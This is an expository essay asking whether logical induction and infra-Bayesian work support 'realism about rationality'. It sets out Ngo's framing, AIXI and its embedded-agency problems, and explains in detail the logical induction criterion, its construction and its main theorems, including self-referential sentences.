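# Logical Induction and Infra-Bayesian Physicalism as Evidence for Realism about Rationality

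## What realism about rationality claims, and what an existence proof would show

Realism about rationality is the view that reasoning and intelligence have a simple, powerful and exact theory, including an ideal that real reasoners approximate. The phrase comes from a debate among AI safety researchers over whether mathematical work on idealized agents helps much in understanding the AI systems people build. Two bodies of work are discussed in that debate as candidate pieces of such a theory. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2016, is a criterion for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, is a theory of decision for agents whose uncertainty cannot be represented by a single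 probability distribution. Its later extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, also stops treating the agent as separate from the rest of the physical world. Defenders of realism can cite both to argue that an exact theory of good reasoning must be possible, because parts of one already exist.

How far that argument goes depends on what realism claims, and on what exactly the theorems prove to exist.

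### Momentum, fitness and the limit of intelligence

The AI researcher Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He compared momentum, which has an exact equation and which physicists can prove things about, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is just as important to biology, but biologists can't write a simple formula for an organism's fitness because it depends on its whole body, its genes and its surroundings. According to Ngo, realists expect intelligence to turn out to be like momentum, but he doubted that it would. He thought a realist would also find it natural to believe in an ideal decision theory and in an objectively right degree of confidence for any given evidence, even for a reasoner with limited computing power.

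Many readers disliked the comparison, partly because population genetics is a good mathematical theory with fitness at its centre. A wiki page on the dispute is titled *Something like realism about rationality* because the participants don't even agree on what the dispute is about.

By 2020 Ngo had separated the question of how lawlike the workings of intelligence are from "realism about rationality". He kept that name for a claim about the limit of ever greater intelligence, that "perfect rationality" is well defined, at least according to the best understanding anyone will ever reach. The disagreement that mattered to him was how much we can learn from this limit about the AI systems whose behaviour worries people. Fitness again illustrates the difference between the two questions. Biologists can say that one organism is fitter than another, and they have good mathematics for how the fitter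 variant spreads, but "perfect fitness" probably means nothing. Someone could likewise accept that one mind is more intelligent than another, and that laws govern both, without believing that increasing intelligence has a limit worth studying.

The restated version is easier to test against formal work, but it also shows a limit of that work, since proving that an ideal is well defined does not by itself establish that a neural network resembles it.

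Ngo has since written that his position changed "dramatically" and that he now "basically" endorses something very close to realism about rationality, the view he had named. He wrote this in a comment under *Agent foundations* by Alex_Altair (2025), a post that defends mathematical research on agency.

### AIXI, the ideal that Ngo did not count

In 2018 an exact theory of an ideal agent was already available, and Ngo refused to count it. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an agent that trades signals with an unknown environment: at each step it sends an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. It treats every computer program $q$ as a hypothesis about the environment and gives a program of length $\ell(q)$ the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so that shorter programs count for more (this is Ray Solomonoff's universal prior). It discards the programs that contradict what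 it has seen so far, and then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, on the understanding that it will go on choosing in the same way until the last step $m$. In the notation of Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, the action at step $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\, U(q, a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

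where $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would answer the actions with exactly those observations and rewards. The alternating maxima and sums are the planning: a maximum wherever AIXI chooses, a sum wherever the environment replies.

Hutter, in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), called AIXI "a mathematical 'solution' of the AI problem", but granted that it is more a definition than an algorithm. No computer can run it. Ngo's separate objection was that AIXI is brute force. Physics covers everything an organism does, but nobody would call it a simple and powerful description of biology, and he thought AIXI covers intelligence in the same unhelpful way.

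### Agents inside the world they reason about

Abram Demski and Garrabrant, both at MIRI when they wrote their survey, find a different fault with AIXI, which they explain by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He sees the screen, presses buttons, and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can think about and alter herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei, but every human and every computer is an embedded agent like Emmy.

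Demski and Garrabrant argue that Emmy's problems differ in kind from Alexei's, so an approximation to AIXI that needed less computation would not solve them. They do not object that AIXI is impossible to run, since a theory can explain something without giving a practical procedure. In classical Bayesian theory, a reasoner assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and updates them by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Emmy's problems arise because this theory makes three assumptions that hold for Alexei but not for her.

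Logical omniscience is the assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The laws of probability include it, because anything that follows from what the reasoner is certain of must get probability 1. Suppose someone who knows the rules of arithmetic has a minute and a pencil to estimate how likely a particular 400-digit odd number is to be prime. The rules determine whether it is prime, so probability theory permits only the answers 0 and 1. A sensible answer is about 1 in 460, roughly the share of primes among odd numbers of that size, but the theory cannot explain why this is better than 1 in 2. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This argument does not help either, because an opponent with a computer can test the number and then offer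 such bets, so only a reasoner who knows every consequence of its beliefs is safe from all Dutch books.

Starting from a computable assignment of probabilities to mathematical statements and updating it on each new proof does not fix the problem. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so the starting point contains no correct hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant report that the resulting beliefs swing wildly as proofs come in.

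That failure is an instance of a more general failure of realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Bayesian prediction keeps one guarantee without this assumption. If a hypothesis $h$ starts with weight $\pi(h)$ and assigns probability $h(e)$ to the whole run of evidence $e$, then the reasoner assigns $e$ a probability of at least $\pi(h) \cdot h(e)$. The reasoner's total log loss therefore exceeds that of $h$ by at most $\log(1/\pi(h))$. For a hypothesis with a starting weight of 1 in 1,024, this difference is at most ten bits in any environment.

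But this guarantee is about predictions, and it only compares the reasoner with hypotheses on its own list. Suppose a coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads two times in three or one time in three. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the heads-heavy coin and each tail halves them, so if the odds began even, they are $2^{H-T}$ after $H$ heads and $T$ tails. The difference $H-T$ will eventually pass any bound in both directions, so the reasoner will become 99.9 per cent sure of one false hypothesis, later 99.9 per cent sure of the other, and will keep alternating however much data it sees.

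An embedded agent cannot solve this problem by adding hypotheses to its list, because a complete model of its world would include a complete model of the agent, which the agent has no room to store. Even AIXI, which has no size limit, has no hypothesis for a world that contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI's hypotheses are the environments that some program can approximate from below, and that AIXI itself is not computable even in this weak sense.

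The remaining assumption is the Cartesian boundary, named for Descartes's division of mind from matter. It separates the agent from its environment, so that the two interact only through actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist with a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite. If AIXI controlled a robot that could wave a strong magnet over its own memory, it could consider a world where its button presses stop having any effect after the magnet passes, but it would have no hypothesis in which the magnet changes which buttons it would press.

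Without a boundary, the agent's beliefs are also part of what the beliefs are about. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who must map a road while it is being built. The builders read the map and deliberately build something different, so any map this person could draw is inaccurate.

Wyeth and Hutter remove the boundary between agent and environment in the most direct way, with a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions and the incoming signals together as one sequence, using a universal prior over such sequences. They consider a very simple environment that returns each action, a 0 or a 1, as the reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the agent never properly learns this rule, and the probability it gives to an unbroken run of correct copies goes to zero. This is a worst case in which an adversary picks the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would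 ever pick such a sequence itself. Rescaling the prior so that its probabilities add up to one also restores learning, at least in deterministic environments. So the result shows that the learning guarantees do not automatically carry over when the boundary is removed, but it falls well short of showing that AIXI-like agents cannot be embedded.

A theory can drop one of the three assumptions and keep another. Reflective oracles, which MIRI researchers introduced in 2015, let an agent like AIXI include other such agents among its hypotheses by randomizing the answer wherever a definite one would produce a paradox. That restores realizability among agents that model one another, but these agents have unlimited computing power, so they remain logically omniscient. Logical induction does not assume logical omniscience, infra-Bayesianism does not assume realizability, and infra-Bayesian physicalism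 is an attempt to do without the boundary.

### Meeting a criterion and having the right one

Someone who calls a theorem an existence proof for a theory of rationality might mean that an exact criterion exists and that some reasoner can meet it. They might also mean that the criterion is the right one, so that meeting it amounts to reasoning well. Mathematicians can usually prove that a reasoner can meet the criterion, but realism needs the criterion to be right.

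An agent can meet an exact optimality criterion without this being evidence in its favour, as happened with AIXI. A policy is "Pareto optimal" if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. This sounds like a minimal demand on any rational agent, and Hutter proved that AIXI meets it. Jan Leike and Hutter then proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that every policy meets it in AIXI's class of environments, including the policy of pressing the same button forever. If a rival policy does better somewhere, the two must at some point choose differently, and the class includes an environment that gives reward forever after the original policy's choice at that point and never after the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, so the original policy is still Pareto optimal.

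Five questions help to tell what a proposed existence proof has achieved:

1. Is the criterion exact?
2. Can a computable reasoner meet it?
3. Does it imply good properties that nobody wrote into it?
4. Is it unique, or one of many?
5. Does it bear on the systems that people build?

The first four concern whether the ideal makes sense, and the last concerns the other half of Ngo's restatement, whether the ideal is informative about real systems. A theory can do well on some and badly on others. For example, AIXI is exact once someone has chosen the machine $U$, but no computable reasoner can match it. Some algorithms approach it from below, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that the brute-force ones need very rapidly growing computing power to keep gaining intelligence at a steady rate.

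A realist cares most about whether a definition implies good properties that its designer didn't write into it, because a definition that keeps doing so looks more like a discovery than a stipulation. AIXI has both written-in and unwritten properties. It earns the highest expected reward if the environment comes from the universal prior, but Demski and Garrabrant call this fairly trivial because it is essentially the definition of AIXI. The bound on its prediction loss is stronger evidence for realism, because Hutter's formula doesn't explicitly require AIXI to predict as well as every computable predictor, yet it does so up to a constant.

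AIXI does poorly on uniqueness. Its behavior can depend heavily on the choice of $U$, even though any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), demonstrates this with a "dogmatic prior" that can be built for any computable policy. The prior adds a twin to each environment and gives it far more weight than the original. The twin behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. This is still a legitimate prior over the same class of environments. An AIXI with this prior will follow the policy unless the policy's expected future reward is already very low, and it is just as optimal by its own prior as any other AIXI.

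Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, still regard AIXI as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence. They see a theoretical link to current practice because training a very large model to predict text can count as a resource-bounded approximation to universal prediction. They also concede that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI, comparing it to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a recipe for a combustion engine. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubts that theories of rationality will ever be precise enough for engineers to build further layers of abstraction on them.

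## The logical induction criterion

A reasoner without logical omniscience needs some other standard for its probabilities, one by which 1 in 460 is a better estimate than 1 in 2 of the chance that a 400-digit odd number is prime. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a question like this, whose answer already follows from what the reasoner knows and could be settled by thinking for longer. The logical induction criterion is a test for a whole sequence of belief states about such questions, which the reasoner revises day by day as proofs come in. Roughly, the sequence passes if nobody with limited computing power could win unlimited money by betting against it.

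*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) traces the problem back at least to 1950, when I. J. Good recognized that coherent probabilities require logical omniscience and proposed a weaker condition for limited reasoners. In 1967 Ian Hacking suggested letting a reasoner break a law of probability until someone proves the implication that the law depends on, but this leaves open which probabilities to assign before the proof. Haim Gaifman had already worked out in 1964 what coherent beliefs about logical sentences would look like after unlimited thinking, and later researchers looked for ways to approach them. Abram Demski described a computable procedure in 2012 that becomes coherent in the limit. This guarantee is weak, because a reasoner can meet it and still hold absurd beliefs about each sentence until that sentence is proved. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a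 more attractive distribution in 2013, but Will Sawin and Demski proved that no computable procedure can even approximate it. Their proof applies to any beliefs that are coherent in a weak sense, avoid unfounded certainty, and become certain of a true generalization after taking in all its instances. A computable method has to give up one of these properties, and logical induction gives up the last.

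### Prices, proofs and traders

Garrabrant et al. set the problem up as a market. Every sentence $\varphi$ of a formal language has a share that is worth \$1 if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's belief state on day $n$, $\mathbb{P}_n$, assigns prices between 0 and 1 to a finite list of sentences and a price of 0 to all others. If $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi) = 0.75$, the reasoner gives $\varphi$ a probability of 75 per cent and will buy or sell shares in it at 75 cents.

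Proofs come from a deductive process, which is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \subseteq \dots$. The set $D_n$ holds the sentences that have been proved or revealed by day $n$. In the standard example, it contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

Most bets are still unsettled on any given day, so the definition needs a way to value them. A "world" assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day $n$ if it makes everything in $D_n$ true and treats "not", "and" and "or" correctly. A plausible world doesn't have to get arithmetic right, so until the deductive process produces something relevant to whether a given 400-digit number is prime, the number is prime in some plausible worlds and composite in others. The set of plausible worlds, written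 $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$, shrinks as proofs come in.

A trader is a procedure that produces one trading strategy for each day. The strategy for day $n$ is a formula that takes the prices up to and including that day and gives the number of shares to buy or sell in each sentence. Traders face two restrictions:

- A program must be able to write out the strategy for day $n$ in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$. This is what "efficiently computable" means here.
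- The number of shares must vary continuously with the prices. A trader can't buy a whole share at every price below 50 cents and sell a whole share at every price from 50 cents up. It has to change over gradually, though the interval can be as narrow as it likes.

A trader does not have to estimate whether any sentence is true. For example, one permitted strategy compares the price of $\varphi$ with the price of "not not $\varphi$". If $\varphi$ is cheaper by $\delta$, the strategy buys $\delta$ shares of $\varphi$ and sells $\delta$ shares of "not not $\varphi$". This profits from the inconsistent prices, whatever $\varphi$ means.

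Now let $T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})$ be the trade on day $i$, including the cash that changes hands. For any world $W$, the value $W(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}}))$ is the trader's net worth on day $n$ if $W$ is how things really are. The trader exploits the reasoner if the set

$$\left\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \right\}$$

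is bounded below but not bounded above. In other words, some fixed sum covers the trader's worst plausible loss on every day, while its best plausible gain eventually passes any limit. A sequence of prices $\overline{\mathbb{P}}$ satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process $\overline{D}$ if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a sequence is a logical inductor over $\overline{D}$.

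The definition requires the limit on losses to hold in every plausible world, but the gains only have to grow in some plausible world, and they may never turn into cash. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but neither one separately. A trader buys ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents each and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents each, for \$5 in all. Once "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" appears in $D_n$, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least \$10 in total, even though Peano arithmetic never proves which of them pay.

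### A weaker Dutch book condition

Under the classical Dutch book condition, a reasoner is irrational if a bookie who may use any logical fact can guarantee them a loss of even one cent.

The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, describes the new criterion as a weak version of this condition. It only rules out bookies that an efficient (polynomial-time) program can imitate and that can make unlimited profits without ever risking more than a fixed amount. A reasoner can therefore meet the criterion even if it loses a dollar to someone who tests the 400-digit number on a computer.

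I think the restriction to polynomial time is an adjustable part of the definition. Garrabrant and his co-authors chose it mainly because polynomial-time programs are convenient to combine.

The same method works with other classes of trader. If only linear-time programs could trade, the resulting inductor would take less computation to run and would detect fewer patterns.

### A reasoner that underprices true sentences

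The simplest example comes from Garrabrant and colleagues. A reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share every day. By day 9 the trader has spent \$4.50, and its plausible net worth ranges from −\$4.50 to +\$4.50. The proof arrives on day 10, when the trader holds ten shares that cost \$5 and are worth \$10 in every plausible world, so it is \$5 ahead. It then gains another 50 cents a day, reaching \$55 by day 110. The trader exploits the reasoner because its gains keep growing and it never risked more than \$4.50.

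The reasoner could stop this trader by waiting for proofs and then correcting the price. A family of sentences whose proofs come later and later is harder to deal with. Imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence "on input $n$, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Each $\varphi_n$ can be proved by running the program on input $n$. Suppose this proof appears on day $2n$, and the reasoner prices $\varphi_n$ at 60 cents on day $n$.

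A trader that buys one share of $\varphi_n$ on every day $n$ will do well in reality, but it does not exploit the reasoner. By day 100 it has spent \$60, and only the first 50 sentences have been proved. In the worst plausible world the other 50 are false, so the trader has lost \$10. Its worst plausible loss reaches \$100 by day 1,000 and keeps growing.

A more patient trader buys only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that each share is settled before it buys the next:

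| Day | Settled profit before buying | Worst plausible net worth after buying | Best plausible net worth after buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$0.00 | −\$0.60 | \$0.40 |
| 2 | \$0.40 | −\$0.20 | \$0.80 |
| 4 | \$0.80 | \$0.20 | \$1.20 |
| 8 | \$1.20 | \$0.60 | \$1.60 |
| 1,024 | \$4.00 | \$3.40 | \$4.40 |

This trader never risks more than 60 cents, and its profit has no upper limit, although it needs about a million days to reach \$8. A logical inductor therefore can't keep pricing these sentences at 60 cents. It can't keep pricing them at 99 cents either, because a profit of one cent per share also grows without limit. The gaps between the price and \$1 on the trader's buying days must have a finite sum, so they must approach zero. Raising prices only on days that are powers of two isn't enough, because another trader could buy on days 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on.

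### Why a computable logical inductor exists

An exact criterion does little to support realism if nothing can meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm to prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. The algorithm combines all the traders into a single firm and, each day, finds prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

The logical induction algorithm needs a list of all efficient traders, meaning those that run in polynomial time. No program can decide in general whether another program does, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day $n$ it runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, that trader makes no trade. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and no others.

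A single trader that takes unlimited risks could ruin the firm. So for each trader, and for each whole number of dollars $b$, the algorithm makes a copy that can't lose more than $b$ in any plausible world. Suppose the budget is \$5 and the trader is already down \$3 in some plausible world. It has \$2 left in that world, so if today's trade would lose \$4 there, the copy makes only half the trade. If the original trader's net worth has already fallen to $-b$ in some plausible world, the copy stops trading for good. A trader that exploits the reasoner has limited losses by definition, so a large enough budget leaves its trades unchanged.

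**Combining them.** Write $B_n^{k,b}$ for the trade on day $n$ of the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$. The firm's trade is the weighted sum

$$F_n = \sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} 2^{-k-b} \, B_n^{k,b}$$

Trader $k$ joins only on day $k$, and copies of a trader with sufficiently large budgets behave identically, so the sum reduces to a finite calculation. The firm can lose at most $\sum_{k,b} 2^{-k-b} \cdot b = 2$ dollars, but its gains are unbounded if any one trader's are. For example, trader 10 with a budget of \$3 has a weight of 1 in 8,192, so if it makes a million dollars, the firm receives about \$122 from it and loses at most \$2 on all the others. So if any efficient trader exploits the reasoner, the firm does too.

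**Finding the prices.** The firm's strategy for day $n$ depends on that day's prices, which the algorithm has yet to choose. Continuity makes this solvable. Consider a rule that adjusts a proposed set of prices $V$ by raising the price of whatever the firm would buy and lowering the price of whatever it would sell:

$$\mathrm{fix}(V)(\varphi) = \max\big(0, \min(1,\; V(\varphi) + F_n(V)[\varphi])\big)$$

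Here $F_n(V)[\varphi]$ is the number of shares of $\varphi$ that the firm would buy at prices $V$, with sales counted as negative. The rule is continuous and turns any list of prices between 0 and 1 into another such list, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only sentences priced at \$1 and sells only sentences priced at \$0, because any other trade would move the price. Neither kind of trade can make a profit in any world.

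For example, suppose two traders trade shares in one sentence. At a price $p$ between 50 and 90 cents, the first buys $0.9 - p$ shares and the second sells $p - 0.5$. Their combined demand is $1.4 - 2p$, so the rule takes $p$ to $1.4 - p$, whose fixed point is 70 cents. At that price the first trader buys a fifth of a share and the second sells a fifth, so they have in effect traded with each other. If the first trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling, there might be no price at which the demand cancels out.

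The fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through rational prices until it finds some at which the firm gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. Continuity guarantees that such prices exist near the fixed point. Checking a candidate takes finite work, because the firm's gain at those prices depends only on the truth values of the sentences it trades that day. Over all days the firm gains at most $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$ dollar. It therefore doesn't exploit these prices, so no efficient trader does either.

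In a comment on Yuan's post, Oscar Cunningham called the firm a "super-bookie" and pointed out that it is computable but not efficiently computable. The reasoner can outdo every polynomial-time trader because it has more computing time than any of them.

### What the criterion implies

The main theorems have similar proofs, which assume that the prices lack some good property, describe a trader that would profit from the defect, and conclude that the prices don't satisfy the criterion. The discussion below assumes that the deductive process eventually proves everything that follows from some consistent set of axioms, such as those of Peano arithmetic.

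**Convergence.** The price of each sentence approaches a limit, $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi)$. If the price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could make at least 20 cents per share on every swing by buying low and selling high. The trader has to limit its position, because buying ever more shares before each sale would mean taking unlimited risks. In the proof, it never holds more than one share. Because prices converge, the price of a single sentence can't keep up the wild swings that Demski and Garrabrant reported for simple updating on proofs.

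**Coherence in the limit.** The limiting prices define a probability distribution over all the worlds consistent with the axioms, so theorems have a limiting price of 1 and refutable sentences have a limiting price of 0. Suppose $\varphi$ and $\psi$ can't both be true, but their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents while the price of "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" settles at 80. Once the deductive process has established that $\varphi$ and $\psi$ exclude each other, a trader can make a riskless profit of 10 cents every day by selling "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" and buying $\varphi$ and $\psi$ separately.

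If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price sank towards zero, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on, halving the maximum price each time. It would spend no more than \$1 in total, but its holdings would grow without limit, and there would always be a plausible world in which every share was worth \$1. The proof needs the rule that gains in a single plausible world are enough to count as exploitation, because these shares never pay out.

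**Learning patterns before the proofs arrive.** Coherence in the limit is a modest achievement by itself, and Garrabrant and colleagues see the main appeal of their criterion in how early the beliefs become reasonable. If a polynomial-time program can write out a sequence of theorems $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \varphi_3, \dots$, then

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) = 1$$

The reason is a version of the patient trader from the earlier example that buys whenever the price is too low and its previous purchase is settled. The result holds however long the proofs take. If $\varphi_1$ takes 10 days to prove, $\varphi_2$ takes 100 and $\varphi_3$ takes 1,000, the reasoner will still, from some day onwards, be nearly certain of each $\varphi_n$ by day $n$. The theorem gives no bound on when that day comes. *Logical Induction* compares the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who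 could check only some of the results that Srinivasa Ramanujan sent him without proof. After enough of them had proved correct, he had grounds to trust the next one before checking it.

The same holds for relations between sentences that are individually hard to predict. For example, the slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$. The reasoner may have no idea which, but its day-$n$ prices for the three corresponding sentences will add up to almost exactly \$1 when $n$ is large. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling one share of each and waiting. Ordinary coherence also requires this, but only of a reasoner that has already worked out all the consequences of its beliefs.

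A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the things it gives an 80 per cent probability turn out to be true. A logical inductor has a similar property on any efficiently generated sequence of sentences that the axioms can prove or disprove. If it prices infinitely many of these sentences near 80 cents, and the share of true ones among them approaches a limit, that limit is about 80 per cent. If the limit were 90 per cent, a trader could keep buying at 80 cents and gain about 10 cents a share on average.

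The condition about a limit is needed because the frequency of truth in a sequence may never settle down. Garrabrant and colleagues construct such a sequence in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on whether some extremely distant digit of $\pi$ is even. A reasoner that can't predict those digits should give every sentence a probability of 50 per cent. But by the end of the fourth cluster, 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences have the same truth value, so at least 90 per cent or at most 10 per cent of them are true, and the right probabilities look badly calibrated. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the reasoner's record keeps coming back arbitrarily close to good calibration. Another theorem shows that the bias disappears where the reasoner can learn how earlier sentences in a sequence turned out before it has to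 assign a probability to the next.

A reasoner can also fake calibration easily, for instance by giving 80 per cent to some sentences it knows are true to raise the average. A related theorem guarantees a property that is harder to fake. If a sequence of sentences has a frequency of truth $p$, and no efficient method can pick out a subsequence with a different frequency, even by consulting the market's prices, then the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ approaches $p$. So if distant digits of $\pi$ are unpredictable in this sense, the reasoner will give a probability of about 10 per cent to each claim that such a digit is a 7. This nearly explains why 1 in 2 was a bad answer to the question about the prime. A reasoner that kept giving 1 in 2 for large odd numbers would lose money without limit to a trader that bet on the rarity of primes.

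**Prediction of observations.** The last of these results connects logical induction with AIXI. Add new symbols $b_1, b_2, b_3, \dots$ to the language, with no axioms about them, and let them stand for a stream of observations, such as the bits from a camera. The limiting prices then give a probability to every finite string of bits $\sigma$. Let $M(\sigma)$ be the probability that Solomonoff's universal prior gives it (its technical name is the universal semimeasure). For some constant $C > 0$ and every string,

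$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma) \ge C \cdot M(\sigma)$$

The total log loss of $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ therefore exceeds that of Solomonoff's prior by at most $\log(1/C)$, however long the stream. If the inequality failed for every $C$, a trader could spend a dollar on strings priced far below their weight under $M$. Its average payout, weighted by $M$, would be many times what it spent, and in some plausible world the payout must be at least the average. The trader could make its plausible gains unlimited by dividing its money among more and more extreme cases of underpricing.

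The reverse inequality fails, since no constant multiple of $M$ is at least as large as $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ on every string. Even when the reasoner starts from pure logic, $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ gives positive probability to all the axioms of Peano arithmetic being true together, while Solomonoff's prior gives this probability zero when sentences are encoded as bits. That is one reason conditioning his prior on more and more axioms doesn't produce a good reasoner about mathematics. However, the comparison concerns the limiting prices, which a computable reasoner only approaches.

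### Many properties from one condition

Before stating their criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that they or earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm to have two of these: it is computable, and no efficient trader can exploit it. Formal versions of ten others follow from those two, including all the results above and theorems about the reasoner's beliefs about itself. The algorithm lacks three of the properties: it isn't efficient, it can't direct its effort towards a question that matters for a decision, and it doesn't become certain of every true generalization. It is unclear whether it has the last two, which concern reasoning from false mathematical assumptions and using old evidence for new theories.

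This is the kind of evidence that a realist would hope for. The definition doesn't mention frequencies, simplicity or Solomonoff, yet it implies several properties that had been on philosophers' lists of desiderata for decades. It also excludes a great deal, unlike Pareto optimality, which every policy in AIXI's setting satisfies. A sceptic can reply that the breadth is less surprising than it looks, because the criterion quantifies over every efficient trader and so covers any fault that an efficient program could detect and bet on. That seems to explain why the proofs work, but it doesn't make the result trivial, because nothing guaranteed in advance that a computable reasoner could withstand all of these traders at once.

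The philosopher David Corfield raised a different doubt in the comments on Yuan's post. Mathematicians often come to believe a conjecture because it resembles something already proved, and he thought any fairly complete account of mathematical belief should include this. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, answered that a logical inductor does learn one kind of analogy. If a program can efficiently write out two lists of hard-to-decide sentences whose matching entries are usually true or false together, the prices on one list will come to reflect the prices on the other. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies take the form of two matching lists. Benson-Tilsen also argued more generally that if human mathematicians make their creative leaps by some procedure, then presumably a polynomial-time trader can use the same procedure, and the inductor's prices must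 become at least as accurate as the trader's predictions. But the inductor has access to that procedure only because it runs through every efficient program, so the guarantee would hold even if nobody ever found out how mathematicians make those leaps.

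## Sentences about the reasoner's own beliefs

A logical inductor is a computer program, and Peano arithmetic can describe what any program does, so some of the sentences that the inductor has to price are about its own prices. Any reasoner that must answer "true" or "false" will get some sentences of this kind wrong. By Gödel's diagonal lemma, for any property that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that provably holds exactly when it has that property itself. So there is a sentence $\chi$ equivalent to "my price for $\chi$ today is below $p$", where $p$ is some number between 0 and 1. Suppose the reasoner may only use the prices 0 (for "false") and 1 (for "true"). If it prices $\chi$ at 0, the price is below $p$, so $\chi$ is true and the reasoner is wrong. If it prices $\chi$ at 1, the price is not below $p$, so $\chi$ is false and the reasoner is wrong again.

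Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth uses the same trick. In the general form given in *Truth and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025), a consistent formal system with even modest expressive power can't contain a predicate that holds of exactly its own true sentences. Logicians usually respond by moving the truth predicate into a separate language, which then needs a further language for its own truths, or by allowing some sentences to be neither true nor false.

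Replacing truth values with probabilities does not escape the problem. Suppose a coherent probability assignment $P$ gives probability 1 to exactly the true statements about its own values, and let $G$ be a sentence equivalent to "$P(G) < 1$". Then $P(G) = 1$ if and only if $P(G) < 1$, which is a contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) derives a similar contradiction from a principle that looks harmless, that if a sentence has probability 1, then the statement that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. A reasoner that can talk about its own probabilities must therefore accept some error in its beliefs about them.

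### Why the price converges to p

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor gets by with an error that vanishes over time. Take one paradoxical sentence for each day, so that the axioms prove

$$\chi_n \leftrightarrow \big(\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) < p\big)$$

for every $n$. Then

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) = p$$

To see why, let $p = 0.5$ and suppose that the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ is 40 cents or less infinitely often. On each of those days $\chi_n$ is true, because its price is below 50 cents. A trader that waits for each share to be settled before buying the next makes at least 60 cents each time and never risks more than 40 cents, so it exploits the reasoner. If the price is 60 cents or more infinitely often, the sentences on those days are false, and a trader can exploit the reasoner by selling shares for at least 60 cents that never pay out. The same argument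 works for any fixed distance from 50 cents, however small, so the price has to approach 50 cents.

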